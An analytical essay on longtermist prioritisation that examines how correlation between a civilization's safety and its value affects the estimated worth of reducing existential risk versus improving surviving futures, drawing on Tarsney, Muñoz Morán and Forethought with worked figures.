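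Tarsney multiplies probabilities as if they were independent. He gives space settlement and a very low rate of cancelling events a probability of one in a thousand each. He then adds the possibility that people surround stars with computers running simulated minds, so that an average star supports 10^25 happy lives at a time instead of 300 million. He gives this a probability of one in a million if humanity settles space. On these numbers, reducing existential risk does about 160 billion times as much good as spending the same money on public health.

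Nearly all of that figure comes from futures that are both very stable and full of simulated minds. Tarsney allows only for a favourable correlation between the two. If they never occurred together, but each kept its own probability, the figure would fall by a factor of more than 100 million, to about 1,200, and risk reduction would still easily beat public health. The conclusion is therefore much more robust than the estimate, but it could still fail if stable civilizations were bad. Without the simulated minds, risk reduction is 47 times as good as public health, and almost all of this comes from civilizations with the low rate. If the stars they settled had large negative value, risk reduction would do harm.

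In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán of Rethink Priorities pairs each of four paths for risk with each of five paths for value, but leaves the likelihood of each pair to future work. Taking a simple average of the twenty results would treat risk and value as independent, an assumption he doesn't make.

### Reweighting the twenty combinations

Muñoz Morán's four paths for risk are:

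- constant risk
- a time of perils
- two dangerous periods, each followed by a safer one
- an exponential decline.

Value can stay constant, or it can grow in proportion to time, its square or its cube. On the fifth path, called logistic, it grows explosively and then levels off. He calculates what it would be worth to remove one ten-thousandth of the risk for five years. His unit is one year of the world as it was in 2023, with about eight billion people. These are some of his results:

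| | Constant value | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 0.0005 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.009 | 54,600 | 8,620 |

Moving from constant risk to a time of perils makes the cut 18 times as valuable if value is constant. Moving from constant value to cubic growth makes it about 680 times as valuable if risk is constant. If the two effects simply multiplied, making both changes would raise the value about 12,000-fold. It actually rises 110-million-fold, because growth is worth far more to a safe civilization. (Muñoz Morán's text says that under a time of perils the cut is worth 11 million times as much with cubic growth as with constant value. The figures in his table give about six million.)

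This interaction makes the average very sensitive to which risks go with which values, as the next table shows. In the table, a future is safe if it follows one of the two paths on which risk is low outside the dangerous periods. The other two paths count as dangerous, since his exponential decline gives nearly the same results as constant risk. Safe and dangerous futures are equally likely. Value has a one-half chance of staying constant and a one-eighth chance of following each of the four kinds of growth. These probabilities stay the same throughout the table, and only the pairing of risks with values changes.

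| Pairing | Average value of the cut | Average without logistic growth |
|---|---|---|
| Value independent of risk | 3,600 | 4,100 |
| Safe futures static, dangerous ones growing | 24 | 0.08 |
| Safe futures growing, dangerous ones static | 7,200 | 8,300 |

If all safe futures are static, the average falls by a factor of 150. Almost all of what remains comes from logistic growth, which is fast enough to produce a lot of value before a dangerous civilization dies out. Without logistic growth, the average falls by a factor of nearly 50,000. But if all safe futures are growing, the average only doubles, because half of them were already growing.

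A weaker correlation lowers the average much less. If a quarter of safe futures grow, instead of half, the correlation coefficient between safety and growth is −0.5 and the average is still about 1,800. If only one in twenty grows, the coefficient is −0.9 and the average is about 380, roughly a tenth of the figure under independence. The average falls to 24 only if we are certain that no safe civilization grows, and the arguments about surveillance and world government are far from establishing that.

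### Surviving or Flourishing

Correlation matters differently to the choice between making survival more likely and making surviving futures better. With Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, Forethought calculates that closing 1% of the gap between Flourishing and its maximum does 36 times as much good as removing 1% of the risk of existential catastrophe. Closing the gap by that much is worth 1% of 80% × 90%, or 0.0072, while the reduction in risk is worth 1% of 20% × 10%, or 0.0002.

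This calculation assumes independence. If C is the covariance between survival and value, the ratio becomes

(0.72 − C)/(0.02 − C).

In Forethought's example of well-run and badly-run worlds, C is 0.0162 and the ratio is about 185. The correlation hardly changes the numerator but cuts the denominator by four-fifths, because catastrophes mostly destroy worlds that would have had little value anyway.

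A negative correlation has the opposite effect. Suppose worlds with 19% Flourishing have a 38% risk, and those with 1% Flourishing have a 2% risk. Surviving and Flourishing still average 80% and 10% across the possible worlds, but catastrophes now mostly destroy the better ones. The average rescued world has a Flourishing of 18%, and the ratio falls to about 20.

Efforts to improve the future may also succeed mainly in certain worlds, but Forethought sees no strong reason to think those worlds are less likely to survive. Even if the efforts succeeded only in badly-run worlds, they would lose less than a quarter of their value, because 62% of those worlds survive, compared with 80% of all worlds. In the same example, rescued worlds lose four-fifths of their value, because well-run and badly-run worlds differ far more in quality than in their chance of survival.

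The correlation can move the ratio by a factor of about nine, from 20 to 185. Uncertainty about the averages matters more. Forethought considers values for Surviving from 65% to 99% and for Flourishing from 50% down to 1%, which give ratios from 1.9 to 9,801.

The ratio compares only the scale of the two problems, meaning how much good it would do to solve the same fraction of each. It doesn't measure how much of either problem a given amount of money or work would solve. Forethought guesses that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as Surviving but also 10 to 100 times less tractable. Greater neglect makes extra work more valuable, and it guesses that this roughly cancels the lower tractability.

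Tractability is lower for several reasons. A single foundation or country can stockpile protective equipment or build bunkers without anyone else's agreement, but rules about who owns the resources of other solar systems, or what rights AI systems should have, probably need regulation and often international agreement. Many of these questions will also arise later than the most urgent dangers, so early work on them is more likely to turn out irrelevant. Some people may also resist changes that would improve the distant future at their expense.

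Flourishing is neglected because there is little demand for it, and that may also make it hard to improve. Most people don't want to die, and they may be willing to pay a great deal to reduce a danger once they understand it. At the US government's figure of about $10 million per life, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to remove a 0.1% chance that everyone in the country dies. There is no comparable demand for using distant galaxies well, so advocates have to persuade people to care as well as inform them.

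Forethought replies that tractability rarely varies as much as scale or neglectedness. If each doubling of resources produces the same progress, a problem ten times harder than usual would need about 1,000 times the resources to get a tenth of the way to a solution. Few problems are that hard unless nobody can think of any way to attack them. A decade ago, preventing AI takeover and engineered pandemics also looked nearly hopeless, but research and new organizations have since given people useful things to do. These examples are encouraging, but they come from two fields that Forethought knows well, and fields that stayed hopeless are easier to forget.

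If Flourishing is at the unfavourable end of both guesses, 100 times less tractable and only 10 times as neglected, it still has a 3.6-fold advantage under independence, 18-fold with the positive correlation and twofold with the negative one. If it were 1,000 times less tractable, it would be ahead only with the positive correlation. The correlation therefore affects whether Flourishing comes first only if it is less tractable than Forethought thinks.

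### Whether duration swamps quality

One objection to studying this correlation is that futures differ so much in length that differences in quality hardly matter. A civilization that lasts a thousand times as long as another can be somewhat less pleasant and still have more total value.

In Tarsney's model of space settlement, over much of its range, risk reduction is far more valuable when the yearly rate of cancelling events is lower, because the civilization lasts longer and has time to reach far more stars. Lowering that rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 makes risk reduction 10,000 times as valuable. A settled star in the safer civilization would have to be worth a ten-thousandth as much as one in the riskier civilization to offset this gain.

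If civilization stays on Earth, the same change makes risk reduction only ten times as valuable. The effect weakens further at very low rates, because Tarsney assumes that an Earth-bound civilization ends within 500 million years, when the Sun makes the planet too hot. Lowering the rate from one in a billion to zero makes risk reduction only 27% more valuable. That advantage would disappear if the perfectly safe civilization were just over a fifth worse.

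In Muñoz Morán's figures, growth can outweigh duration. The cut in risk is worth 20,000 times as much in a dangerous future with logistic growth as in a static future after a time of perils. The objection doesn't apply to Forethought's comparison, because survivors last about a billion years in both well-run and badly-run worlds and only quality differs.

Even where duration dominates, the estimate still depends on the quality of the longest futures, which supply most of the value.

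Tarsney notes that the correlation would also be weaker if civilizations drifted between good and bad institutions or moral norms, so that a long future contained both. Knowing that a civilization was badly run when it escaped a catastrophe would then be little help in predicting its next million years. He worries that the good and bad periods could cancel out, leaving survival with almost no expected value, but he thinks an exact balance would be an improbable coincidence.

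### Whether the sign is too uncertain to use

The correlation between a world's safety and its value could be positive, because incompetence makes a world both dangerous and unpleasant, or negative, because harsh control makes it safe but unpleasant. Sittler offers another reason to expect a positive correlation. If life became inescapably bad for the people in charge, they could end it or choose not to have descendants, so a civilization that lasts is probably tolerable for its rulers. The powerless have no such choice, so a society could last indefinitely while treating them badly. Sittler's example is farmed animals, including the 65 billion chickens that people killed for meat in 2016.

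In these models, if two opposite correlations are equally likely, the expected value of reducing risk is exactly the same as under independence, so someone who can't tell which sign is right can ignore the correlation. In the reweighting of Muñoz Morán's figures, the average of 24 and 7,200 is about 3,600. In Forethought's example, removing all risk is worth 0.0038 with the positive correlation and 0.0362 with the negative one. The average is 0.02, the same as under independence.

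To get the overall ratio, one has to average the value of each kind of work before dividing. This gives 36, whereas averaging the ratios themselves, 185 and 20, incorrectly gives about 103.

Someone who is 80% confident in the positive correlation should use a ratio of about 69, which is nearly twice the independent figure but much closer to it than to 185. Moderate confidence about the sign is therefore worth taking into account, but it shouldn't change priorities dramatically.

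The objection is weakest when people compare particular projects. They may have no idea whether safe futures are better overall and still have good reason to think that deflecting an asteroid saves better futures than preventing a deliberate war. Uncertainty about the sign is also a reason to investigate it when the answer would change a decision. Suppose Flourishing is 1,000 times less tractable than survival and 10 times as neglected. Someone who assumes independence should then work on survival, but should switch to Flourishing if they learn that the correlation is strongly positive.

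### What a joint estimate would need

The simulation Sittler suggests would not be hard to run, because Muñoz Morán has already published code that accepts any path for risk and any path for value. The difficulty is choosing the probabilities. His twenty combinations require seven separate judgements if risk and value are independent, three about risk and four about value, and nineteen if they are not.

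Forecasters could start with something simpler. For each major danger, such as asteroids, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI takeover, they would estimate:

- the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe this century
- the expected value of the future if civilization survives
- the expected value of the future in worlds that would have perished from this danger if nobody had prevented it
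- the risk that those rescued worlds would face in later centuries.

Existing calculations lack the third estimate, and nobody can check it directly because nobody observes which worlds would have perished. Forecasters could instead answer questions about near misses. For example, they might estimate the share of people who will live in democracies in 2100, first without any assumptions and then assuming that a country uses a nuclear weapon in war before 2050. A large difference would suggest that worlds close to nuclear catastrophe are worse in other ways. But the attack itself could damage democracy, so forecasters would also have to estimate how much of the difference it caused. Democracy is also not the same as moral value, and forecasters who expect the same events may disagree about how good those events would be.

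Nobody appears to have published a survey that collects these estimates together. The 2008 Oxford survey, which Tarsney describes as an informal poll of 19 workshop participants, collected estimates of the probability of extinction. The median was 19%, but that doesn't show how good the participants expected a surviving future to be.

Forethought comes closer by listing three pairs of values for Surviving and Flourishing, though as a range of reasonable views and not as a forecast of which values go together:

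| Surviving | Flourishing | Scale of non-flourishing relative to non-survival |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |

In these pairs, the safest future is also the worst. If the three pairs are equally likely, the overall ratio is about 12. Treating Surviving and Flourishing as independent, with the same values for each, would raise it to about 28. Both ratios are well below the roughly 100 that Forethought suggests after allowing for uncertainty, because the first pair contains nearly all the value that catastrophes could destroy. Forethought leans towards the higher ratios. Giving the first pair a probability of 3% instead of a third would raise the overall ratio to about 140.
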